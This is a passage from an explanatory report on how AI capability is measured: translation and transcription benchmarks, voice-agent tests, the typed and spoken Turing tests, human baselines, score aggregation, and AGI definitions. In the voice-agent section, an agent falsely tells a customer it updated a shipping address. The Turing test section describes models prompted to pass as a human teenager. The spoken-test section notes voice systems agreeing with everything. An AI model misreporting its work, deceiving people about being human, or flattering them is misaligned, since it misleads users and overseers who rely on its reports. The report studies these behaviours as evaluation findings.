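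Zouhar and colleagues' benchmark tests newer models on deliberately awkward material. It has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, and contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed it. On the 911 text examples chosen for evaluation, human translations passed 99% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 44%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35% and Google Translate 3%. Because the examples were selected for difficulty, these figures don't show how well the systems translate in ordinary use. The people who wrote the human translations also wrote the rules, which gave them an advantage. When other bilingual raters scored a sample without seeing the rules, the human translations averaged 81 and Gemini's 77. After the raters read the rules, the averages were 91 and 68.

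The benchmark shows that a model can translate most texts well and still make mistakes that a bilingual person would spot if told where to look. This fits Bar-Hillel's view that a person would have to check the output, although the mistakes are now much rarer.

### Large languages and small ones

A claim that an AI "can translate" needs to specify the languages, since the world has roughly 7,000 of them. Among the 2025 systems that people rated for English into Ukrainian, scores ran from 79.8 to 90.3, so the choice of system made only a modest difference. For English into Icelandic, which has far fewer speakers, scores ran from 10.5 to 77.6, and Claude 4 scored 47.8. One or two systems at most could translate into Icelandic, and even the best scored ten points below the human translator.

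Translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, were far worse. Kocmi and colleagues call them largely unusable, and systems often answered in Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. But the human translation also scored below 10, and the raters barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.17. Either the human translation was very poor or something went wrong with the rating. The test gives no reason to think that any system could translate into Maasai, but it can't measure how far the systems fell short.

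A shortage of text doesn't always have this effect. Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India and Nepal, has little text for training, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9 and beat the human translation. Bhojpuri's close relation to Hindi, which has plenty of text, probably helped. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 1.7 in the same language. WMT's 2026 list added Northern Sámi and two small languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. Results for such languages are probably more informative than another one-point gain in German.

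The differences between languages are also evidence against the old belief that translation alone would prove general intelligence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same knowledge of the world and ability to reason whether it was translating into Czech or Maasai, but it lacked the necessary knowledge of Maasai. A brilliant person who had never learned Maasai would fail too, and that wouldn't show they were unintelligent. But that person could learn the language, and a translation test doesn't measure whether a model could do the same.

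## Transcription and spoken conversation

Transcription is an odd item for a list of general abilities, since a program that can do nothing else can still transcribe very well. Holding a spoken conversation is much more demanding because the other person can bring up any subject and usually expects an answer within about a second.

### Counting the wrong words

The standard score for transcription is word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript that people have made or checked, using the fewest possible corrections. It then counts the words that the system replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions):

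word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a doctor dictates the seven-word sentence "the patient does not have a fever". A system that drops "a" has made one deletion, so its word error rate is 1/7, or about 14%. Dropping "not" instead gives the same error rate but changes the transcript to "the patient does have a fever".

Professionals make this mistake too. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) lists the most common errors in a careful human transcript of informal phone calls. The transcript left out "not" 13 times and added it 10 times in about 21,600 words.

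The rate can also exceed 100%, because a transcript can contain any number of inserted words. If someone says "yes" and the transcript reads "yes it is", there are two errors against one word in the reference, so the rate is 200%.

### The 2016 claim of human parity

Microsoft said it had matched humans at transcribing telephone conversations two years before it made the same claim about translation. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) used two standard sets of recordings. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

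IBM had its own transcribers measured the following year, and the results were quite different.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Professionals, as measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Best professional, as measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft had included the recordings in a contractor's weekly batch of work without comment. One person transcribed them and another corrected the result. IBM's contractor had three people transcribe everything, listening three or four times, and a senior colleague checked their work. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) adds that IBM's transcribers could use the rest of the conversation as context, which also helps.

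IBM's figure is for the best of its three transcribers, but even the worst had an error rate of only 7.8% on CallHome after checking. Microsoft's system had therefore matched ordinary commercial transcription but was still well behind careful transcription of calls between friends. The Switchboard result also made the machines look better than they were. Saon and colleagues note that 36 of the 40 test speakers appear in the training data, and that their own models were very good at memorising speech patterns.

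### Accents, noise and languages

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the leading speech recognisers have a word error rate of about 4.4% across a mix of public test sets. The top system makes errors on around 2% of words in speech read aloud and 5% to 12% in spontaneous speech. In 2005, state-of-the-art systems had word error rates of 20% to 30%.

Some of this progress may come from models fitting to public benchmarks rather than transcribing better. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), from the voice-technology company Hume AI, examined 11 recognisers from a public leaderboard. One check used recordings whose official transcripts contain mistakes, and some models reproduced those mistakes instead of what the speaker said. Another check silenced names and numbers in the audio to see whether models would still write them. Most of the 11 showed signs of fitting to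 the benchmark on at least one of four such checks. The problem largely disappeared when a generic synthetic voice read the same passages, which suggests that the models had memorised particular recordings. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data "contamination". These results are preliminary, but they are a good reason to prefer test recordings that developers have never seen.

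Hume AI made a private test set of about 17 hours of audio and tested 40 systems on it. The table gives the range of results for the ten best.

| English recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Native accents | 4.4% to 7.0% |
| Indian, Nigerian, Filipino and similar accents | 6.6% to 13.0% |
| Music in the background | 2.6% to 4.0% |
| Noise in the background | 12.5% to 19.5% |
| Conversation between two people | 6.5% to 8.8% |

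The accent test contained only about an hour of audio, but *CARB* (2026) found a similar result, with error rates roughly twice as high for heavily accented speech as for native speech.

Newer systems have not consistently narrowed this gap. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. They compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that the systems handled worst in each set. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In the most extreme case, the error rate on one accent rose by 65 points from one system to the next.

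Picking the worst accent makes the gap look large, and some of the newer systems were meant to cover many languages rather than achieve record accuracy in English. But recognition of some accents could get worse without developers noticing. The technical reports for these systems describe 61 evaluations on English test sets, and only 12 of those accounted for variety of accent at all.

Results for other languages depend heavily on how people are speaking. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on sentences read aloud and on spontaneous speech from YouTube. Scribe v2 is a transcription system from ElevenLabs, and Gemini 3.0 Flash is a general model from Google.

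| Error rate | Scribe, read aloud | Scribe, spontaneous | Gemini, read aloud | Gemini, spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.7% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 11.7% |
| Indonesian | 2.9% | 22.9% | 3.7% | 24.2% |
| Korean (characters) | 3.8% | 11.8% | 4.2% | 16.8% |
| Japanese (characters) | 2.4% | 30.0% | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 13.5% | 44.4% | 12.8% | 41.2% |

People would also find the YouTube clips harder, so weaknesses in the systems explain only part of the difference. Still, someone who saw only the first column would badly misjudge how well Scribe transcribes ordinary Japanese speech.

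For languages with little recorded speech, even the best systems can be close to useless. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports a word error rate of 47.5% for the top-ranked system in Bambara, which millions of people speak in Mali. The recordings were also easier to transcribe than everyday Bambara, in which speakers constantly switch into French.

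AI very probably transcribes clear recordings of common English accents at least as accurately as a typical person, which was the standard in the survey of AI researchers. Whether it meets that standard in a noisy room or with a less common accent depends on how well a typical person would do, and the accuracy of the professionals in the Microsoft and IBM tests is a poor guide to that.

### Why transcription says little about generality

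Scribe and Parakeet transcribe speech but cannot write an essay or fix a program. Scribe had the lowest average error rate of the 40 systems in Hume AI's comparison, at 6.7%. Parakeet, an NVIDIA model with only about 0.6 billion parameters, had an error rate of 8.3% and worked 411 times faster than people speak.

Narrow systems can also beat general ones by a wide margin. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) compared speech recognisers, each built for one of three Ghanaian languages, with Google's general Gemma models. The single-language recognisers did poorly on recordings of the Bible, with word error rates of 54% to 75%, but Gemma 3n's rates were 216% to 344%, so it was mostly producing words that nobody had said. Each test had only 50 samples. The Gemma models are also small, and larger general models may well do better.

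General knowledge of language does help with some speech. In Hume AI's test, recognisers that include a language model did especially well on conversation, probably because they can guess mumbled or half-finished phrases. But guessing can also hide a speaker's mistake. Suppose a teacher asks what seven times eight is, and a child answers "fifty-four". A recogniser that has the question as context may write "fifty-six". *CARB* found that context reduced errors overall but made models more likely to write down the expected answer when the speaker had given a different one. For anyone marking the child's work, that harm outweighs the overall gain in accuracy.

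Passing a transcription test is weak evidence of generality, and European guidelines on general-purpose AI exclude models trained only for transcription. It is stronger evidence when the same model can also write, code and translate, because the model can then apply those abilities to spoken input. Companies with strong general models still build separate ones for speech. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced three, for conversation, live translation and transcription.

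### Two ways to build a system that talks

The older design is a chain of separate programs:

1. A detector decides that the caller has finished speaking.
2. A recogniser turns the speech into text.
3. A language model writes a reply, and may also look up an order or make a booking.
4. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

A developer can choose the best program for each step and read the text passed between steps to find out what went wrong. But a mistake in one step carries into the next. If the recogniser drops "not", the language model gets a sentence with the opposite meaning and no sign that anything is missing. Each step can also add delay, and an ordinary transcript leaves out tone of voice, so "fine" looks the same whether the caller is pleased or furious.

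In the newer design, a single model takes in audio and produces audio, so it can use the caller's tone in deciding what to say and how to say it. Some of these systems are "full duplex", meaning they listen while they speak, so a caller can interrupt them. Whether a chain of programs counts as one general system is a separate question from how well it talks.

The direct design has had less of an advantage with tone than one might expect. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* gave 15 voice systems, including some chains, the same scenarios once as audio and once as a transcript. Across nine natural scenarios, four systems responded better to the audio and ten responded worse. Across ten scripted scenarios, ten systems did better with the audio and five did worse. A chain built around GPT-4o responded most appropriately to emotionally ambiguous speech, though by a tiny margin. With so few scenarios, the rankings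 could easily change, but access to the sound doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well.

### Delay and interruption

A text model can work on a problem for a minute and discard its first three attempts before the user sees anything. A voice model has to start talking almost at once, and it can't take back what it has said.

The effect appears in OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, which lets developers choose how much the model reasons before it speaks. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a newsletter article, reports that at the lowest setting the model began speaking after 1.12 seconds and scored 71.8% on a test of spoken reasoning questions. At a high setting it took 2.33 seconds and scored 96.6%. Both delays are longer than the half second that the article suggests is the limit for natural conversation.

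A voice system has to speak at the right times as well as respond quickly. It should carry on when a caller says "mm-hmm" but stop when the caller says "no, the other order." *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured how three direct voice systems handled this in simulated phone calls with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
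| Average time to respond or stop talking | 1.14 s | 0.90 s | 1.15 s |
| Responds or stops when it should | 69% | 100% | 83% |
| Starts before the caller has finished | 21% | 14% | 84% |
| Ignores coughs, "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people | 54% | 6% | 57% |

OpenAI's system responded whenever it should have, but it also responded to nearly everything it should have ignored. Google's was better at ignoring irrelevant sounds, but it had the lowest score of the three for responding when it should. None of them came close to doing both well. These systems came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and all three companies have worked on the problem since.

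### The same tasks by text and by voice

In 2025, a company's voice assistant often could not answer questions that its text model could answer in writing, contrary to what people tend to assume. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, rewrote 2,931 questions from existing benchmarks so that they made sense when spoken. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 got 74.8% right in text, while OpenAI's voice model, GPT-realtime, got 6.1%. The gap was much smaller on factual questions, at 48.3% against 27.4%.

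Lin and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speech, because GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are different models and only GPT-5 had time to reason at length. They also built a system in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a second model turned the result into speech. This system beat the ordinary voice systems but fell well short of GPT-5 in text, partly because the second model introduced errors.

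*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) makes a somewhat cleaner comparison by running the same scenarios between voice models and between text models. One of the text models, Qwen3-8B, is also the core of two of the voice models. The voice models did far worse than the text models on three of the four tasks, and the gap arose when a model had to respond to its partner. This is good evidence that a model can lose some of its ability when it moves to speech, at least for models this small.

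Ray and colleagues' test has 278 tasks that more closely resemble a job. Each task involves serving a customer of a shop, an airline or a phone company, for instance by exchanging an item and correcting an address in the same call. A program then checks whether the company's database contains the right changes.

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, by text | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, by text | 54% |
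| Three voice systems, clear line and American accents | 31% to 51% |
| The same three, with noise, accents and interruptions | 26% to 38% |

The best voice system on a clear line nearly matched GPT-4.1, an older text model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Much of the gap to GPT-5 may therefore come from having less time to reason. Mishearing also contributed to the gap. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and then couldn't confirm who was calling. In one call, the agent told the customer it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't.

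The effect of accents differed widely between companies' systems. On the shopping tasks, switching from American to varied accents lowered the success rate of xAI's system from 48% to 30%, but Google's only from 45% to 44%. The callers' voices were synthetic, so real accents might give different results.

Voice systems have improved quickly since then. *tau voice benchmarking real time voice agents on real world tasks*, an update from the benchmark's developer, Sierra, reports that the best voice system scored 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. The second score, from xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, should be treated with some caution, because BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that the same model completed 52.1% of the tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark. By either figure, the gap between voice and text had narrowed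 a lot by the spring but had not closed.

This benchmark is the closest match to the survey's telephone-banking item, but it compares voice systems with text models instead of human operators. Its database check also can't measure how annoying a system is.

People don't always prefer the system that completes the most tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest preference rating, 1046, and completed 74.6% of its tasks. A chained system from ElevenLabs completed 90.5% but was rated 937. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means people would choose the Google system over the ElevenLabs one about 65% of the time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, a task such as booking a dental appointment counts as completed only if the system takes every required final action correctly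 and no unintended ones. A caller may enjoy the conversation without noticing that the booking failed.

### The typed Turing test and a spoken one

Turing's imitation game is the most famous test of conversation, and a language model passed a version of it in 2025. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided after at most five minutes which was the person. The 1,023 games typically had about eight messages each.

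| Machine | Share of games in which interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human much more often than they chose the real person, but only when it had a persona.

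Jones and Bergen wrote a persona prompt instructing the model to be a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, to use some slang, to leave out full stops and to keep most replies under five words. They chose it after trying five prompts on seven models. Without the persona, the model still had the rules, recent news and the instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human.

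Jones and Bergen respond to the objection that the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit. They argue that developers could train a model to behave this way without any prompt, and that taking on a role from a short description is part of what makes these models flexible. That seems right, and the model still had to improvise every reply while competing with a real person who was also trying to seem human.

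The more serious problem is that the persona prompt told the model not to show much knowledge of the world. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something were usually right, so a model that displayed everything it could do would have revealed that it was a machine. Turing had expected interrogators to ask for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system is, not a direct test of intelligence. The test was also short, and the two-hour conversation in Metaculus's question about general AI would be much harder to pass by being charming and brief.

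Typing also made the task easier because the model didn't need a convincing voice. The software delayed its messages to imitate someone reading and typing. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) tested nine voice systems from 2025 on the spoken equivalent. Volunteers recorded short conversations with each system in a studio, and 397 other people listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was a person.

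Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4.5's 73%, since listeners heard one conversation at a time and couldn't ask questions. But the researchers had made the test easier for the machines by evening out the pauses, discarding recordings in which a system said it was an AI, and removing many of the human conversations with interruptions.

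The systems scored close to people on remembering what had been said and staying logical. Li and colleagues trace the failures to flat rhythm, misplaced emphasis, weak emotion and a habit of agreeing with everything. When a speaker mentioned a five-day trip to Korea, a typical reply would call it a "fantastic choice". Newer voice models may well do better, but most of these faults have little to do with how many tasks a system can perform.

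## Setting the pass mark and combining the results

Researchers have compared AI with very different groups of people on the familiar tasks. GPT-4's exam answers were compared with those of psychology students. In translation, WMT's systems were compared with professional translators, but the survey of AI researchers asked only about untrained bilinguals. A system can translate better than the bilinguals but worse than the professionals, so "it can translate" is unclear unless the definition specifies whom the system has to match. The definition must also specify how to combine the results when a system passes some tasks and fails others.

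### From an unskilled adult to the best in the world

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scale with five levels of performance. For each level, the table includes a single-task system that the paper placed there.

| Level | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
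| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

The percentiles count only people who have the skill, so the gap between "emerging" and "competent" is very large for skills that take years to learn. If one adult in a hundred could translate from Japanese, the median translator would be better than 99.5% of all adults. An unskilled adult couldn't translate a word, so a program that looked up each word in a dictionary would do better. The two levels are much closer for conversation, which nearly everyone practises daily.

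"Skilled" needs a definition too. Untrained bilinguals probably outnumber professional translators many times over, so counting them as skilled would lower the median to roughly the standard in the survey of AI researchers. The median would be far harder to reach if only professionals counted.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models competent at short essays and simple code but only emerging on most tasks, including mathematics. (The judgement on mathematics is now badly out of date.) They therefore rated the models "Emerging AGI", and they put the definition in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's *Noema* essay at the same level. They objected that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet general enough. They thought most other definitions of AGI came closest to "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached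 at the time.

In Morris and colleagues' framework, a system reaches a level by performing at that standard on most tasks in a wide range. They hesitate to specify what share counts as "most", but expect it to be very high and below 100%, because people are generally intelligent despite having gaps. Showing that a system falls short is easier, since a critic only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

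People who announce AGI often skip these steps. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines two statements made after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so on the scale above they could have meant a level of capability that AI had already reached in 2023 or a much higher one.

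### Measuring the people

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test as the AI. To build one, researchers choose the group, test its members with the same questions, instructions and scoring as the AI, and report how much their results vary. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe several ways this can go wrong.

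Reporting only the average human score doesn't show how many people an AI outperforms. Suppose that people average 50% on two tests. Everybody scores 50% on the first, while scores on the second are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. An AI that reaches three quarters of the human average scores 37.5% on both. It does worse than everybody on the first test, but better than more than a third of people on the second.

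The choice of people can matter just as much. Some benchmarks include results for experts and others for non-experts, often without a breakdown by question, which makes the results hard to combine. Even people in the same occupation can set very different standards, as the professional transcribers in the Microsoft and IBM tests did.

Burden and colleagues recommend screening participants for education and expertise, recording their backgrounds and keeping the test conditions identical. They also want to grade questions by how few people can answer them, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. A few dozen people would be enough to grade an easy question. But a researcher who tried a one-in-100,000 question on 100,000 random people would still have a 37% chance of finding nobody who could answer it. For the hardest questions, they suggest extrapolating from easier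 ones or asking experts to confirm that someone can solve them. The top of the scale, where the strongest AI systems would need to be measured, would therefore depend heavily on a statistical model.

Researchers must also decide which tools people may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open but favour realistic comparisons. For example, they might judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids. Participants recruited online may use AI without saying so, in which case the researcher is partly comparing AI with itself.

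The AI's own set-up can change the result even more. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the organisers' standard software and 99.9% through software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. With a pass mark of 80%, the same model would fail with the first set-up and pass with the second.

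### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A system that passes with a 90% success rate can still be unlikely to succeed ten times in a row. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

| Success per attempt | Ten successes in a row | A hundred in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 80% | 11% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
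| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The pass@k score for code does the opposite, counting a task as passed if any of k attempts succeeds, so a system that succeeds 90% of the time would score almost exactly 100% on pass@10. That score suits someone who needs one working program, but someone who asks an AI to make ten payments needs all ten to be right.

METR's results for GPT-5 showed that real failures are not independent. The model failed some tasks every time and never failed others of similar length. Two systems could both score 90% even if one fails at random and the other always fails the same tenth of tasks. Given ten tasks picked at random from a long list, each system has a 35% chance of completing them all. But if a user picks one task at random and repeats it ten times, the system with predictable failures has a 90% chance of succeeding every time. Its users can also learn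 which tasks not to give it.

Checking also improves the results. If someone notices half of the failures and the system retries those once, a 90% success rate per step becomes 94.5%, and the chance of ten successes in a row rises from 35% to 57%. People make mistakes too, and much of their reliability at work comes from noticing and correcting them. For the pass mark to be fair, people and AI should therefore have the same opportunities to check their work.

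Very few capability checklists mention any of this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to test AI systems that act on a user's behalf, lists consistency and robustness as things to measure alongside skills such as navigation and tool use. The *Noema* list has nothing equivalent.

### Four ways to combine five scores

Suppose that two systems take tests of essays, code, translation, transcription and spoken dialogue, each scored from 0 to 1. An uneven system scores 0.9 on the first four and 0.1 on dialogue. An even system scores 0.74 on everything. There are several standard ways to combine n scores, x₁ to xₙ:

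- arithmetic mean = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n
- geometric mean = (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)
- harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ)
- minimum = the lowest score

The table also shows what happens if the uneven system's developers raise its dialogue score to 0.2, or instead make it perfect on the other four items.

| Rule | Even system | Uneven system | Uneven, dialogue at 0.2 | Uneven, other four at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
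| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Geometric mean | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The arithmetic mean lets strengths fully offset gaps, because a point gained on any item makes up for a point lost on any other. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so doubling a score of 0.1 makes up for halving a score of 0.9. Strengths offset gaps even less in the harmonic mean, where perfecting the other four items adds almost nothing while dialogue stays at 0.1. With the minimum, strengths don't offset gaps at all, because only the lowest score counts.

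Counting passes can reverse the ranking. With a pass mark of 0.7, the even system passes five items and the uneven one passes four. With a mark of 0.8, the uneven system still passes four, but the even one passes none.

No rule is right for every purpose. If the scores are chances of success and a job needs all five tasks to go right, the even system completes the job about 22% of the time and the uneven one less than 7%. A user who only wants essays and code would do better with the uneven system. Someone assessing a system's generality probably cares more about gaps than that user does, but it is hard to say how much more.

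The arithmetic mean also depends on how the list divides the work into tasks. If someone adds summarization as a sixth item and the uneven system scores 0.9 on it, the system's mean rises from 0.74 to 0.77, although the system hasn't changed. Lists with several overlapping text tasks inflate the average of systems that are good with text.

Generality comes in degrees, so reporting how many tasks a system passes at each of several pass marks is more informative than calling it "general". For example, a report could say that a system is competent at nearly all the tasks and expert at a third of them. Morris and colleagues similarly recommend that developers document the mix of levels a model reaches on different tasks.

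### How the rules classify real models

Burden and colleagues tried out such rules on 15 language models, to help regulators decide which models count as general-purpose under EU law. They started with 14 abilities that an earlier study had drawn partly from psychology, including memory, vision, navigation and judging one's own confidence. To make testing practical, they cut these to the four that they considered most relevant:

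- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They accept that other choices would be defensible.

Their method measures abilities instead of averaging benchmark scores, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much each of more than 16,000 benchmark questions demands of each ability. A question might need very little searching but a lot of logic. To test a model's logic at level 3, researchers take the questions that demand level 3 logic and drop any that demand more than level 3 of another ability. This makes them less likely to mistake a failure of reading for a failure of logic. The model's ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right.

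These ratings can also help predict results on new tasks. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, a separate prediction program gave the first a higher chance of success at least 85% of the time. An informal list has no such check on whether results on its items predict results on other tasks.

Changing the average made little difference. OpenAI's o1 had the largest gap, with an arithmetic mean of 5.33 and a harmonic mean of 5.19. The pass mark mattered far more:

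| Pass mark | Models that qualify, by any of the three means |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 of 15 |
| 4.0 | 4 of 15 |
| 4.5 | 1 of 15 |

Burden and colleagues say a score of 4.0 is roughly where models that experts would call general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, qualify. But in their own figures GPT-4o falls just short at 3.90, while a small open model from DeepSeek passes with 4.13. A regulator who used this pass mark would have to justify counting the DeepSeek model as general-purpose but not GPT-4o.

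Pass/fail results were also sensitive to the choice of rule and pass mark. When a model had to reach the mark on every ability, the number of qualifying models fell quickly as the mark rose. More lenient rules admitted models that fell short on an occasional ability, and changing the required number of abilities by one could reclassify several models. The study suggests three out of four as one possible rule, but leaves the final choice of rule and mark to the authorities.

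The choice of average probably mattered so little because of which four abilities remained on the list. Language models learn all four from large amounts of text, and their scores on them were fairly even. The original 14 abilities also included memory, vision and hearing. If the study had tested those, some models would very probably have scored close to zero on at least one, and their harmonic means would have fallen sharply.

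### A definition with ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it includes memory, vision and hearing among those abilities. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the definition.

That theory, named Cattell-Horn-Carroll after three psychologists, comes from a century of results on many kinds of mental test. Psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it to some degree.

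Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten abilities worth ten points each, and scored two models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
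| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The familiar tasks count for little here. Out of 100 points, writing is worth 3, transcribing speech 4, and speaking naturally and keeping up a conversation 3. Code and translation are not on the list. Doing well on these tasks would therefore earn about 10 points directly, though writing an essay also draws on knowledge, reading and reasoning. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but scored 27% overall.

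This is because Hendrycks and colleagues designed the definition to measure basic mental abilities, not specialised skills that people pay for. They say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. So a model could become far more useful to a software company without gaining a point.

The scores still contain pass marks, although the total hides them. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by one of the definition's authors, reports that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of questions in a test of obscure facts. On the definition's scale, GPT-5 got 0 out of 4 for avoiding such errors. A model can therefore get zero because it falls below the pass mark, even if it doesn't always fail. The definition also describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so scoring requires judgement and different graders may reach different totals.

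Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The examples are in English, the knowledge questions are selective, and the list leaves out physical skills. Equal weights are one reasonable choice among many. A score of 100% means mastering everything on the list, so an ordinary graduate would probably score lower. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could reach 90% without being able to store new memories. They recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

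It is harder to decide whether workarounds should count. A model that can't store memories may keep weeks of notes in its prompt, and one that misremembers facts may look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. People use notebooks and search engines too. The best reply is that long prompts take a lot of computation and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. If so, a long enough test would reveal the weakness, and nobody would have to decide what counts as real memory.

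The website for *A Definition of AGI* lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there doesn't seem to be a published total for any 2026 model. GPT-5's 57% is a poor guide to current systems because the model dates from August 2025. Khoja and Hiscott examined the missing points and concluded that models could gain most of them through ordinary engineering, but that storing long-term memories would need a breakthrough. Khoja put the chance of a company releasing a model that scores above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

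### Replacing the average with a stricter score

Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI to an engine that its worst parts hold back. An arithmetic mean fits badly with that view. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that makes it harder for strengths to offset gaps. It uses a formula that includes all the earlier means as special cases:

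Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Mₚ is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati averages Mₚ over every p from −1 to 1. The table shows this method applied to the ten abilities, using a slightly different total of 58% for GPT-5.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
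| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based score | 7% | 24% |

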